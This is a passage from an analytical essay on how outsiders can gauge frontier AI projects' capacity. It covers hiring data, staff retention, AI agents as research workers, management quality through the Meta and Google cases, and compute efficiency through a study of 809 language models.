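A later rise in total headcount at these companies is therefore weak evidence that their research teams have grown as much. Anthropic's sales, finance and recruitment teams did grow faster than its technical ones, a shift in the direction the postings suggested.

Anthropic was still hiring substantial numbers of people to build AI, though. By the estimates above, technical staff made up slightly more than half of its growth in the year to September. Many of them are engineers, whose vacancies don't count as research.

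The comparison also works poorly for developers inside larger companies. Denain and Hutcheson could learn little about DeepMind's sales plans from its vacancies, because Google's existing sales organisation sells Gemini.

The number of job postings doesn't show how many people a project will hire. Denain and Hutcheson point out that a single listing for a research engineer might lead to one hire, ten or none. OpenAI's 21 openings for chip development made up 3% of its listings, so it had around 700 listings. At that time it reportedly planned to add 3,500 people by the end of the year. To do that, it would have to hire several people from many of the listings, or fill and replace the whole list about five times.

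A snapshot of vacancies also overstates the share of hiring that goes to jobs that take longer to fill. Suppose a company hires equal numbers of researchers and salespeople, but fills a research vacancy in three weeks and a sales vacancy in nine. On a typical day, its website will show three times as many sales vacancies as research vacancies. The research shares of 12% and 7% could therefore be too low, or too high if research vacancies take longer to fill than others.

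Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* lists a daily archive of Anthropic's and OpenAI's job postings, which Epoch was still updating in late November 2026. An analyst can use the daily copies to work out how long each listing stays up and to count new listings instead of open ones. The archive can't show whether a listing disappeared because the company hired someone or because it stopped trying to fill the job.

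### Signs of ability

Publications, degrees and former employers are the easiest signs of ability to look up. In 2025, Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of the Hoover Institution, a research institute at Stanford University, used such records to study the people who wrote five DeepSeek papers. They were able to trace where about 200 of them had studied and worked. Of these, more than half had never left China to study or work, and only about a quarter had spent time at an American institution.

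These results show that reputation can be a misleading measure of ability. An analyst who ranked projects by how many of their researchers came from Stanford or Google would have put DeepSeek far down the list, shortly before its models impressed the industry. The study was limited to people whom DeepSeek chose to name.

Citations have become less useful as a measure of researchers' ability because the leading projects now publish less. The 2023 technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's architecture, the training compute and how OpenAI built the dataset, so the people who solved the project's hardest problems got no detailed paper for others to cite. A scientist who spent the same years at a university may have thousands of citations. A difference in citations between two projects therefore partly reflects how openly each one publishes and how many of its people became known before they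 joined.

Retention and movement between employers can be measured without relying on publications. SignalFire, a venture capital firm, studied both in its 2025 report on technology workers. It found that engineers had become more likely to leave OpenAI and DeepMind for Anthropic than to move the other way, by about 8 to 1 for OpenAI and nearly 11 to 1 for DeepMind (Fortune, 2025). Of the people who had joined each company at least two years earlier, Anthropic still employed 80% at the end of their second year, compared with 78% for DeepMind, 67% for OpenAI and 64% for Meta.

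The difference between Anthropic and DeepMind is too small to be meaningful. Contrary Research's growth figures imply that Anthropic had only about 190 employees in 2022, and in a group that size, chance could easily move Anthropic's 80% by five points in either direction. The 13-point gap between Anthropic and OpenAI is harder to explain by chance.

If the ratios compare the number of people who moved, a small, fast-growing company will look good because it has many vacancies and few people to lose. Anthropic was smaller than OpenAI or DeepMind at the time, so some of its advantage would have appeared even if engineers had liked all three equally.

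Even a real difference in retention may reflect stock compensation more than ability or morale. IBTimes UK reports that at the end of June 2026, Anthropic employees' stock options were worth $98.2 billion more than the cost of exercising them, but only $50.1 billion of that was in options they could already exercise. People who leave a company usually lose the options they can't yet exercise.

Tiền Phong's *Mỹ*, citing CNN, reports that about 96% of Anthropic's 5,300 employees hold shares worth over $1 million. The head of Hill.com, a firm that tracks private companies' shares, told CNN that very few people leave Anthropic because they know what they would be giving up. This incentive to stay may now weaken, because eligible employees could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day of trading and may sell another 35% after Anthropic publishes its results for 2026.

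Public lists of who has moved between laboratories include only the best-known people. Keenable's *Frontier AI researcher moves since 2025* records 33 moves by 31 researchers among five laboratories between January 2025 and August 2026. Meta gained a group of OpenAI researchers in mid-2025, and a year later more of the moves were to Anthropic or back to OpenAI. Anthropic alone grew by more than 4,000 people in about the same period, so the listed moves are a small share of hiring, though they could still matter a great deal if those few people are unusually important.

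Pay is also hard to interpret. Hale (2026), in *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000*, reports that Anthropic's staff cost $1.711 billion in its latest quarter, or about $108,000 a month for each of 5,300 people. But nearly two-thirds of that was in shares, and the accounting cost of a share award depends on what the shares were worth when the company granted it. If Anthropic's valuation doubles, giving a new recruit the same number of shares costs twice as much in its accounts, even if the recruit is no more able than earlier ones.

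Applicants' preferences hint at whom a project can choose from. According to The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter for software developers, Anthropic and OpenAI accounted for 51% of the requests at one firm that coaches people for job interviews. The two companies evidently have many applicants, although people who pay for coaching may not be typical of them. The figure also doesn't show whether the companies pick the right applicants.

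### Do a few people account for most of the progress?

Contrary Research quotes Amodei as saying in November 2024 that "talent density beats talent mass". He had deliberately slowed hiring to maintain quality. If a few exceptional people account for most of a project's progress, outsiders should largely ignore headcount and find out where those people work.

Employers and investors have acted as if this were true. Meta made some researchers enormous offers in 2025, and investors valued Safe Superintelligence on the strength of a handful of people. These prices show only that the buyers believed it. Anthropic has grown to more than five times as many employees since Amodei praised talent density, although it may have kept its standards.

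Better evidence comes from a 2010 paper in which the economists Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Jialan Wang studied 112 eminent academic life scientists who died early and unexpectedly. Sudden deaths are a useful test because, unlike resignations, they don't depend on how well the research is going. The scientists' collaborators then published 5–8% less than before, adjusted for quality, and didn't recover. So an outstanding scientist makes collaborators more productive, but most of the collaborators' work continues after the scientist is gone.

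This doesn't count the loss of what the eminent scientists would have produced themselves. An AI project may also depend on individuals more than a network of separate university laboratories does. One research leader may decide how to use tens of thousands of chips for months, and a bad choice wastes everyone's work. But an AI project may instead depend on individuals less, since much of its knowledge is in code and records that remain when someone leaves.

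OpenAI's description of its own research supports giving more weight to the bulk of a project's staff, rather than to its few most able people. Researchers have to design an improvement, write tests for it, build the infrastructure to try it at scale, catch the bugs and fit it into the main training run. A failure at any step can hold up all the others, so a project needs both good ideas and enough competent engineers to carry them out.

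Departures provide a rough test of how much a project depends on particular people. OpenAI continued to release leading models after Ilya Sutskever left in May 2024 and Mira Murati, its chief technology officer, left that September. All eight people who wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind most current language models, eventually left Google, which is still among the leaders. Nobody knows what either company would have achieved if these people had stayed, and research already under way can hide the effect of a loss for a year or more.

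The transformer example may also be out of date. Google published the idea, so rivals could use it without hiring its inventors. Now that projects keep their methods secret, a researcher who changes employer may bring knowledge that the new employer can't get from any paper. Secrecy could thus make a few people more valuable to rivals and harder for outsiders to identify.

Properly testing the claim that a handful of people matter most would require a record of each improvement to a model, who was responsible for it and how much it helped. Only the projects have such records. Until someone publishes them, the claim is plausible but unproven, and a list of famous names is a poor substitute for an estimate of the whole team.

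### AI agents as research staff

By 2026, AI agents were doing a growing share of the work. These are programs that use a model to carry out a task over many steps, such as writing and testing code, and a staff count doesn't include them. In September, Anthropic reported that about 30,000 agents were running at once on one of its internal platforms, nearly six for every employee.

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), the company study that also provided the split of technical staff, reports that agents working interactively with employees worked six hours for every hour of employees' own work in August. Financial Express gives a ratio of 19 to 1 for Anthropic's research teams. OpenAI's figure for its research organisation that month was 3.1 days of agent work per day of human work. The two companies may define research differently, and neither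 ratio measures how much an agent gets done in an hour, so the gap doesn't establish that Anthropic's researchers had six times as much help.

Spending on agents has grown much faster than staff. Willison (2026), a programmer, estimates from OpenAI's chart that the median researcher's daily use of agents, at the prices customers pay, rose from about $50 in April to $150 in June and $600 by late August. Epoch AI fitted a trend whose growth rate can change at certain dates, and found that the researchers' spending had recently doubled roughly every month.

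Anthropic shows much the same growth. Rai reports in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* that the value of the company's internal Claude use, at list prices, rose more than 250-fold between January and September, doubling about once a month. In April this value first exceeded what Anthropic paid its staff, not counting shares.

Spending measured at list prices can exaggerate the growth in useful work. Willison guesses that the sharp increase in OpenAI's spending from late July came when employees got access to a new model. A new model that costs more per word raises spending even if researchers request no more output than before. Researchers may also use agents wastefully, since they don't pay list prices themselves.

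Measures of output have risen less. Between December 2025 and May 2026, Financial Express reports, the rate at which Anthropic's engineers contributed code rose about 5.1-fold, but deals per salesperson rose only 1.7-fold and hires per recruiter 1.4-fold. Deals and hires are finished results, while code is only a step towards one. Wilmers and colleagues also compared 192 engineers who adopted coding agents with 74 who didn't during the period, and found a sharp increase in the adopters' code. This is better than a simple before-and-after comparison, but the engineers chose whether to adopt the agents, and more code doesn't necessarily mean a better model.

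People still direct much of the agents' work. At OpenAI, more than half of the successful agent tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and agents did very little high-level planning. Dominguez (2026) notes in *The Agent Workforce Kit* that an agent in an interactive session at Anthropic spends 80% of the time idle, waiting for a person to answer. Wilmers and colleagues conclude that human attention is now the bottleneck. Hochstein (2026), a software engineer commenting on their study in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, objects that they never discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. An idle agent costs little, so it is more useful to ask how much more the company would achieve if someone answered it sooner.

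None of this amounts to a sustained doubling in the pace of research, and neither company had reported one by the autumn. OpenAI believes that agents are "meaningfully accelerating" its research, but expects overall progress to lag behind its figures for code and experiments. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but OpenAI's compute had also grown considerably, so the increase can't be attributed to agents alone.

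Even a large contribution from agents may not double the pace of research. Anthropic, with the help of its own models, rated Claude as "leading" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. If that 26% took no time and the other 74% took as long as before, research would go 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. Doubling the pace would require half of the work to take no time. The real effect could be larger, because agents also help with tasks that people lead, or smaller, because the tasks that Claude "leads" under human supervision are far from instant.

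Agents also make it harder to measure staff and compute separately, because they run on the same chips as the experiments. An analyst who added 30,000 agents to Anthropic's staff and also counted all of its chips would be counting the chips that run the agents twice. But headcount alone omits the agents. If two projects each have 1,000 researchers but only one can spare the chips to give each researcher a dozen agents, that project has the larger research workforce.

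The kind of person a project needs is changing too. The junior share of Anthropic's technical hires fell from 27% to 9%, and its hiring managers now put more weight on judgement and autonomy than on technical expertise. Citations and degrees were never good measures of how well someone can direct a team, and they are unlikely to be better measures for directing AI agents.

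## Can outsiders tell how well a project is managed?

Two projects with the same staff, chips and money can progress at very different speeds because they are managed differently. Managers decide which experiments get compute and which lines of work to stop. They also have to retain key staff and combine many separate research results into one finished model. Suppose managers take six months too long to end a failing line of work that uses a quarter of the project's research compute. That compute is wasted for those six months, but an outsider counting the project's chips would still include the ones that supply it.

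Fitzgerald and colleagues left management unmeasured, but economists have measured it in ordinary companies by interviewing the managers.

### The World Management Survey

Bloom and Van Reenen collected data on 732 medium-sized firms in the United States, France, Germany and the United Kingdom for *Measuring and Explaining Management Practices Across Firms and Countries* (2007). Their method grew into the World Management Survey, which by 2021 covered over 13,000 firms and 4,000 schools and hospitals (Scur, Sadun and colleagues, *World Management Survey at 18*, 2021).

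A trained interviewer telephones a middle manager, such as the head of a factory, and talks for at least 45 minutes about the factory's day-to-day running. The questions are open-ended, so the manager can't easily guess which answers would score well. The interviewer then scores about 18 topics from 1 to 5 on a fixed scale. The topics cover how the factory monitors its work, sets targets, and rewards or promotes people. On performance tracking, for example, a factory gets a 1 if it hardly tracks its performance and a 5 if it does so routinely and thoroughly. The management score is the average across topics.

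The interviewer usually knows nothing about the company in advance, and the manager doesn't know that the interviewer is scoring the answers. A supervisor listens to many of the calls and scores them separately as a check.

Firms with higher management scores tend to have higher productivity, profits and growth. Scur, Ohlmacher and colleagues (2024), in *The International Empirics of Management*, found similar patterns in 14 countries using a cheaper, multiple-choice version of the assessment. They warn that these patterns don't prove good management causes success, since successful firms may have more to spend on management, or better workers may explain both.

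An experiment with Indian textile manufacturers gives stronger evidence. Consultants gave one group intensive help in adopting the practices that the survey measures, while the other group received only visits to collect data. Raising the management score by one standard deviation increased productivity by about 10%. Several years later, the factories still used about half of the practices they had adopted.

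Management may matter more at an AI laboratory than at a textile factory. A factory's managers mostly try to make a known product more efficiently, while a laboratory's managers choose what to try next, and a bad choice can waste an entire training run. If management made only a 10% difference at AI laboratories, outsiders could almost ignore it, because the 90% interval for the compute of Meta's laboratory alone spans a factor of 2.7.

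### From factories to AI laboratories

An interview costs only $300 to $500, but economists need managers' cooperation to survey AI developers. Between 40% and 50% of the organisations that the survey approaches agree to take part, though an AI laboratory has more to keep secret than most factories. A government could make participation compulsory, as US law already does for manufacturers with the multiple-choice version. Even then, anyone interviewing a manager at OpenAI would already know how successful the company has been, which could bias the scores.

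The survey's questions would also need changing, because they leave out innovation and decisions about what to open or close, which are central to a research manager's job. Scur and colleagues are unsure whether the practices the survey measures suit innovative firms. Strict targets at every step might hold back a company that designs new products, but good data and incentives might make a research laboratory more productive.

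The evidence on management scores is mixed. Firms with higher scores hold more patents, and better-managed university departments have better research results. But in a study of government bureaucracies, officials completed more engineering projects where they had more autonomy, and incentives and monitoring didn't have the same benefit. A survey that rewarded close monitoring could therefore give a good research laboratory a bad score.

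Scur, Ohlmacher and colleagues focused on manufacturing because manufactured goods such as shirts are easier to compare than consultancy reports. AI models are more like the reports, since each one is different and a laboratory may release only a few in a year.

### What outsiders can see

Without interviews, outsiders have to rely on whatever becomes public.

| Public trace | What it could show | What else could explain it |
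|---|---|---|
| A leader leaves | Senior staff have lost confidence in the project | A better offer or a wish to start a company |
| A reorganisation | Managers have found a problem and are trying to fix it | A new leader wants to appoint allies |
| A missed release date | Training went wrong, or teams failed to coordinate | Extra safety tests, or a decision to use the chips elsewhere |
| A dispute over compute | Which work the managers consider most important | Compute is scarce everywhere, so some team always loses |
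| Accounts by staff | How the project really makes decisions | Unhappy people have more reason to talk |

A dispute over compute can show what managers' priorities are without showing whether those priorities are right. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's research on controlling future AI systems, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get compute. This suggests that OpenAI's leaders put other work first, but it doesn't show that their choice slowed OpenAI's progress towards AGI. The choice may even have sped up that progress.

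Successful projects also show public signs of turmoil. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and most of the staff threatened to leave before he returned five days later. Within a year, OpenAI released o1, one of the first models trained to reason at length, although an analyst could reasonably have taken the dismissal and staff revolt as a sign of serious trouble.

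The number of traces also depends on how much journalists care about a company and how well it keeps secrets. A badly run laboratory whose staff never talk to the press may look better than a well-run one that leaks.

### Meta from 2024 to 2026

In 2024 Meta seemed to be doing well. It trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100 chips, using about twice as much computation as GPT-4 did, and released it for others to download. By the end of the year, its AI laboratory probably had at least as much compute as Anthropic.

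Llama 4 followed in April 2025 and fell short of expectations, according to NDTV Profit's *Meta AI*. Artificial Analysis, which tests models independently, gave the model's two versions only 18 and 13 points on its Intelligence Index. Meta had also entered a specially tuned version in LMArena, a popular public ranking, and that version did much better there than the one people could download.

In a September 2026 interview that 龙 summarises in *扎克伯格谈Muse*, Mark Zuckerberg said he had thought Llama 4 was on track and was badly surprised when it failed. He blamed his decision to have hundreds or thousands of people work in parallel, as Meta does for advertising and recommendations, and said he now believed that a language model needs a small, close-knit team. If Meta's chief executive couldn't detect the problem with full access to the project, an outsider had little chance of detecting it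 from departures and rumours.

Zuckerberg then rebuilt the laboratory. In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead what became Meta Superintelligence Labs. Wang recruited researchers from rivals but had never worked directly on training a model, according to a Financial Times profile summarised in Exame's *Novo CEO da Meta?* (2026).

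The public signs that autumn were poor. Meta cut about 600 jobs from its AI division, and Yann LeCun, its best-known AI scientist, announced that he was leaving. The signs inside the company were hardly clearer. Wang's year-end progress report contained almost no detail, according to Infobae's *Quién es Alexandr Wang, el joven prodigio de IA en Meta* (2026), which also draws on the Financial Times. *A 44-minute call and a memo* (Witman, 2026) reports that Meta's finance chief warned that failure would be "very, very bad in financial terms". In Cheeky Pint's podcast interview *Muse Wonder* (2026), Zuckerberg recalls that he was about to commit $100 billion or more before anyone had seen the new models.

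The first of them, Muse Spark, came out in April 2026 and scored 52 on the Intelligence Index. The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model* reports that only three models scored higher, although Muse Spark was well behind on multi-step agent tasks. In May, Meta cut about 8,000 jobs across the company. The Second Thoughts newsletter's review of that quarter still described Meta as dysfunctional.

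On 12 October Meta released Muse Wonder. Its strongest version, Muse Wonder Full, scored 56 on Artificial Analysis's index, compared with 58 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 53 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Hindustan Times' *Meta believes Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full models have touched the frontier*. These scores can't be compared with Muse Spark's 52 because the index had changed since April. Within a week, the Financial Times was presenting Wang as a possible successor to Zuckerberg, and Infobae wrote that the launch had changed how people saw his management.

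Wang's methods may well have helped. He describes a flat organisation in which more than 200 researchers report directly to him, according to Huxiu's *Meta首席AI官Alexandr Wang披露Muse内幕* (2026). He compares research to digging for diamonds, where a few rare finds account for most of the value, rather than to building a skyscraper floor by floor. This arrangement might score low on the World Management Survey, because the criteria include having a system to identify which people are doing well and which need help, and one manager can hardly do that personally for 200 people.

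But at the same time, Meta hired new researchers, rebuilt its training methods and gave the laboratory about four times as much compute during 2025. Zuckerberg credited "a large amount of compute and investment" along with rigorous scientific work (The Irish Times, *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta has reached AI ‘frontier’*, 2026). Spending and hiring decisions are part of management too, so an analyst who counts the extra chips and also credits Wang and Zuckerberg for getting them would count the same advantage twice.

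The Llama 4 failure is easier to interpret than the recovery. Anthropic had better models at the time with roughly the same amount of compute, so Meta's problem was probably something other than size. The cause could have been its management, but it could also have been its researchers or its technical choices.

### The merger of Google Brain and DeepMind

Google also reorganised its research after falling behind. In April 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared, it merged its in-house laboratory, Google Brain, with DeepMind, the London company it had bought in 2014. It chose Demis Hassabis, a scientist and co-founder of DeepMind, to lead the combined laboratory, whereas Meta later chose an entrepreneur from outside the company.

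Opinions of the merger have changed with the results. In February 2024 Google had to stop its new Gemini model from generating pictures of people because some were historically absurd, and critics blamed the company's leaders. By November 2025 Gemini 3 led many benchmarks, and the merger looked like a success. In October 2026 Gemini 4 Argon scored 53 on the Intelligence Index, three points below Meta's best model. Epoch AI notes that some observers think Google has become less confident in DeepMind this year. The merger happened in 2023, so later results can't change whether it was a good decision. They may be better evidence of whether it was, but nobody knows what the two laboratories would have achieved separately.

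Gemini 2.5 also casts doubt on Zuckerberg's explanation for Llama 4, that a language model needs a small team. It had 3,000 listed authors and was one of the best models of its time. A small central team may have done most of the work, but an explanation that fits both 3,000 authors and 200 researchers is of little use for predicting which project will succeed.

### Judging management before the results

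People tend to infer good management from good results. In an experiment published in 1975, the psychologist Barry Staw asked groups of business students to forecast a company's sales and earnings. He then told randomly chosen groups that they had done well and the others that they had done badly. Students who were told they had done well remembered their group as more cohesive and motivated than students who were told they had done badly, although the groups hadn't really differed.

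The same thing could easily happen with AI laboratories. Observers can call a leader decisive and a structure flat if the laboratory succeeds, or call the same leader reckless and the same structure chaotic if it fails. The World Management Survey guards against this by using interviewers who don't know how the company has performed, but such interviewers would be almost impossible to find for a famous AI developer.

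A fair test would therefore have to start before the results are known. Analysts would first choose the traces and the scoring rules, then score each project and publish the scores with a date. They would also forecast each project's results from compute, money and staff alone. If the management scores were useful, they would help predict which projects do better or worse than that forecast.

Testing whether an analyst can judge this would take years. Suppose an analyst is right 70% of the time about whether a project will beat the forecast based on its resources. The analyst would need to make about 37 independent judgements to have a four-in-five chance of showing, at the usual 5% significance level, that they do better than a coin toss. If they judged five leading projects every six months, that would take nearly four years. In practice it would take longer, because two judgements about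 the same laboratory six months apart aren't really independent.

The press accounts of Meta and Google aren't such a test, because journalists wrote most of them after seeing the models. Second Thoughts published its criticism of Meta before Muse Wonder came out, and anyone who had used that criticism to predict Meta's next model would probably have underestimated the model. But that is only one judgement, and the newsletter described the present and made no forecast that anyone could score.

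## Can outsiders judge a project's technical approach?

Llama 4 may have failed because of Meta's technical choices rather than its managers. A project can go wrong technically by building a kind of system that will never become AGI, however much compute it gets. It can also build the same kind of system as its rivals but need far more compute for the same result. Outsiders can roughly estimate how much compute a project needs, but they can't yet tell which kinds of system will lead to AGI.

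### The exclusion rule in the 2020 survey

Every leading AI model today uses deep learning, which trains large networks of simple mathematical units on examples. In 2020, Fitzgerald and colleagues found that some researchers thought deep learning could be extended into AGI, while others thought it was fundamentally limited and that AGI needed different algorithms.

Fitzgerald and colleagues didn't take sides. For practical reasons, they left out projects that did only deep learning and related work, unless a project explicitly said it was trying to build AGI. Too many groups used deep learning for them to examine each one, and a list of them all would have shown little except that deep learning was popular.

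OpenAI and DeepMind passed this test, but Google Brain didn't. Fitzgerald and colleagues noted that Google Brain's researchers had worked with DeepMind on AGI, but left it off the list as "not sufficiently focused on AGI". Several of the transformer's inventors had worked at Google Brain, and by 2020 OpenAI was building its GPT models on the transformer. The list did include Cyc, which had been writing down common-sense knowledge by hand since 1984, and Blue Brain, a Swiss project to simulate a brain on a computer.

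Whether a project says it aims to build AGI is a poor guide to its capacity, though it is easy to check. Google Brain had researchers, chips and methods that could move it towards AGI, however it described its work. An analyst measuring capacity would do better to include any such laboratory and record its stated aim separately.

### Will language models be enough?

A large language model (LLM) learns by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Developers then train it further to follow instructions, reason at length and use tools. Many people at the leading companies expect this approach, with improvements, to reach AGI. Sam Altman wrote in January 2025 that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI as people had traditionally understood it.

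Their main evidence is that LLMs have kept improving. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, mostly at OpenAI, found that a model's prediction errors fall along a smooth curve as its size, data and compute grow. Predicting text well isn't the same as being intelligent, but scores on practical tasks have risen too. On DeepSWE, a test of software engineering, DeepSeek's V4 Pro rose from 12.8 points in its April 2026 preview to 62.7 in August, according to OhmyNews' *딥시크, AI에이전트 시대의 룰메이커가 될 것인가*.

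If this view is right, more compute and better training should keep producing gains, including on tasks that critics have declared out of reach. The view would look much weaker if several leading projects trained models with ten times the compute and saw almost no improvement.

Yann LeCun, who left Meta to found AMI Labs, thinks LLMs are a dead end. Brown University (2026) quotes him as calling the industry's bet that LLMs will reach human-level intelligence "complete BS". He accepts that today's models are useful, but argues that a system trained to predict tokens doesn't understand the world (Gamble, *AI for the Real World*).

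LeCun wants to build *world models*, which predict what will happen after an action. A system with a good world model could plan by trying out actions in the model before taking one. The system would learn from video, sound and other sensor data as well as text. A talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* also lists as goals lasting memory, reasoning, and safety that comes from the design rather than later fine-tuning.

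As evidence, LeCun points out that LLMs can pass the bar exam and write code, but there are still no household robots or cars that can drive themselves everywhere, as French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* reports. An LLM that learned to run a household robot reliably would be strong evidence against his view, while an AMI Labs system that learned physical tasks from far less experience than an LLM needs would support it.

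The lack of household robots is weaker evidence than it seems, because such a robot also needs good hands, a low price and a long battery life. It matters even less under GCRI's definition of AGI, which requires reasoning across many domains but not control of a body.

LeCun has also argued that an LLM's mistakes accumulate. If each step has a 15% chance of a mistake that ruins the result, the chance of completing 20 steps is 0.85^20, or about 4%. OhmyNews' *AI에이전트, 딥시크·텐센트·알리바바의 세 가지 답안지* uses the same arithmetic to show that cutting the error rate to 5% raises the chance to 36%. Tencent reports that it cut the hallucination rate of one of its models from about 16% to 5%. Models can also notice and correct some mistakes, which the formula doesn't account for. The argument therefore counts against LLMs only if their error rates stop falling.

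The two camps may never agree on who was right, because the boundary between their approaches is unclear. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, for example, is an LLM trained on both images and text from the start. If a later model also learned from video and could predict the results of actions, its developers could call it an improved LLM and LeCun could call it a world model. A fair test would have to specify both the tasks and the kind of system in advance.

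Investment doesn't settle whether a technical approach is sound either. Smith (2025) reported that AMI Labs was seeking a valuation of about $3.5 billion before it launched, and it has since raised over $1 billion. Brown University takes this as a sign that investors are starting to accept LeCun's view. But LeCun himself says investors have put hundreds of billions into an industry that relies on LLMs, so the investment in his company could just be a small hedge.

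The dispute matters much less for comparing the leading projects with each other than for comparing any of them with AMI Labs. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI all rely mainly on LLMs. If LeCun is right, all five have less capacity than their resources suggest, but their ranking might hardly change. A project that also works on alternatives would lose less. DeepMind, for example, has built a series of world models called Genie.

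### Measuring compute efficiency

Projects that share an approach can still differ in how much they get from the same compute. Suppose that a model's performance *P* depends on its training compute *C*, multiplied by an efficiency factor *A*:

*P* = *f*(*A* × *C*)

Here *f* increases with *A* × *C*, which researchers call effective compute. *A* equals 1 for whichever developer the analyst chooses as the standard. If a developer with an *A* of 3 trains a model with 2 × 10^25 operations, its effective compute is 6 × 10^25. Its model should beat one that the standard developer trained with 5 × 10^25 operations, two and a half times as many. Better data, a better network design or fewer engineering mistakes can raise *A*.

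To estimate *A*, an outsider can compare the training compute of two models that perform about equally well. DeepSeek's V3 (December 2024) and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B (July 2024) suit this comparison because both companies published the necessary figures. For each token, training takes about six operations per active parameter, meaning each adjustable number the model uses for that token. Llama uses all 405 billion of its parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so its training took 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or 3.8 × 10^25 operations. V3 has 671 billion parameters, but it is a "mixture of experts" and uses only 37 billion of them for each token. It was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its training took 3.3 × 10^24 operations.

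DeepSeek reported that V3 scored 75.9% on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test covering many subjects, and that Llama scored 73.3%. V3 did slightly better with 1/11.5 of the compute, so DeepSeek's *A* was at least 11.5 times Meta's in this comparison. Some of the difference may come from techniques that the whole field learned in the five months between the two models. If efficiency was improving threefold a year across the field, those months account for a factor of 1.6, which leaves DeepSeek with about a sevenfold advantage.

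Comparing a single pair of models can mislead, since one may happen to suit the test, but a larger study can fit a curve to hundreds of models.

### The "secret sauce" study

In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026), Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson analysed 809 LLMs released between October 2022 and March 2025. They wanted to know how much of the difference in performance came from compute, from progress that all developers shared, and from techniques that particular developers kept to themselves. They fitted this equation:

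ln(*y*/(1 − *y*)) = constant + 0.789 × log₁₀(*C*) + period + developer + remainder

Here *y* is the model's MMLU-Pro score, corrected for guessing. The left side, the logit, stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where scores are harder to change. The period term captures shared progress, the developer term captures the developer's "secret sauce", and the remainder is specific to the individual model.

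Each term can be converted into an equivalent multiple of compute. The period term rose by 0.692 between the first period (October 2022 to September 2023) and the last (July 2024 to March 2025). Multiplying compute by 10^(0.692/0.789), or 7.5, would raise the score by the same amount. Developers therefore needed about 7.5 times less compute in the last period to reach a given score.

Mertens and colleagues then broke down the rise in the best score, from 30% for Llama 2 70B to 85% for GPT-4.5. They also broke down the drop in size of the smallest model from a major developer that scores at least 15%, from Google's Flan-UL2 to Nvidia's Minitron 4B.

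| Contribution to the logit | Best model | Smallest model above 15% |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer's techniques | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| The individual model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total (rounded) | +2.5 | +0.1 |

Compute at the frontier grew about 5,000-fold, which accounts for more than all of the improvement there. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of frontier performance to compute. Technique matters much more below the frontier, where the compute needed to score 15% fell 50-fold among major developers and nearly 8,000-fold when small developers are included.

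The estimated developer factors also differ widely. DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much from its compute as small developers did, and Microsoft and Nvidia got about 61 times as much. Even models from the same developer varied 41-fold in efficiency between the 10th and 90th percentiles, so one impressive model doesn't show that a project is generally efficient.

The frontier result depends on a doubtful estimate of GPT-4.5's training compute. OpenAI hasn't published the figure, so Mertens and colleagues used an estimate of about 4 × 10^27 operations from the website LifeArchitect.ai. Even at 35% of the chips' rated speed, the top of Epoch AI's range for pretraining, this would have occupied 180,000 H100e for a year. That is nearly half the compute Epoch thinks OpenAI had at the end of 2024, and most of OpenAI's research compute that year went to experiments. If the estimate is ten times too high,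 compute's contribution falls from 2.9 to 2.1, and GPT-4.5 no longer looks so unusually inefficient. Compute would still contribute the most, as it did when Mertens and colleagues left out all the models with compute estimates from that website.

The 50-fold saving below the frontier is more misleading. Nvidia made Minitron 4B by cutting down a 15-billion-parameter model and retraining the result on 94 billion tokens. The study's figure for Minitron, 10^21.4 operations, matches the retraining alone. Nvidia had trained the larger model on 8 trillion tokens, which took about 7 × 10^23 operations, more than Flan-UL2 took. Only a company that already had the larger model could make Minitron with so little compute. Microsoft's high factor may have a similar explanation, because its small Phi models were trained partly on text generated by larger models.

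Rankings of developers also change with the choice of models. The study's published results imply these comparisons between DeepSeek and Meta:

| Models compared | More efficient | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| All 809 | Meta | 2.1 |
| 122 from major developers | Neither | 1.0 |
| The smaller half of those 122 | DeepSeek | 1.8 |
| The larger half of those 122 | DeepSeek | 7.4 |

The last row is consistent with the direct comparison of V3 and Llama and is the most relevant to AGI projects, but it is based on only 61 models. For OpenAI, the full-sample estimate is a factor of about 10, but the 95% interval runs from 0.2 to roughly 550, so we can learn almost nothing from the study about how efficient OpenAI is.

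Mertens and colleagues also left out models that reason at length, because they didn't know how much compute those models used while answering. Including ten of them made frontier progress appear to depend less on scale. Their formula for training compute also misses most reinforcement learning, which has become more important. The Decoder's *Deepseek V3.2 rivals GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro* reports that DeepSeek's post-training budget grew from around 1% of the pretraining cost to over 10% in two years.

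Even if compute did account for 80–90% of frontier progress, it may explain a smaller share of the difference between today's rivals. Compute rose 5,000-fold across the study's best models, but it differed by a factor of only 2.7 among the five leading projects at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's central estimates. A threefold efficiency advantage would be enough for the project with the least compute to match the one with the most.

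### How fast does efficiency improve?

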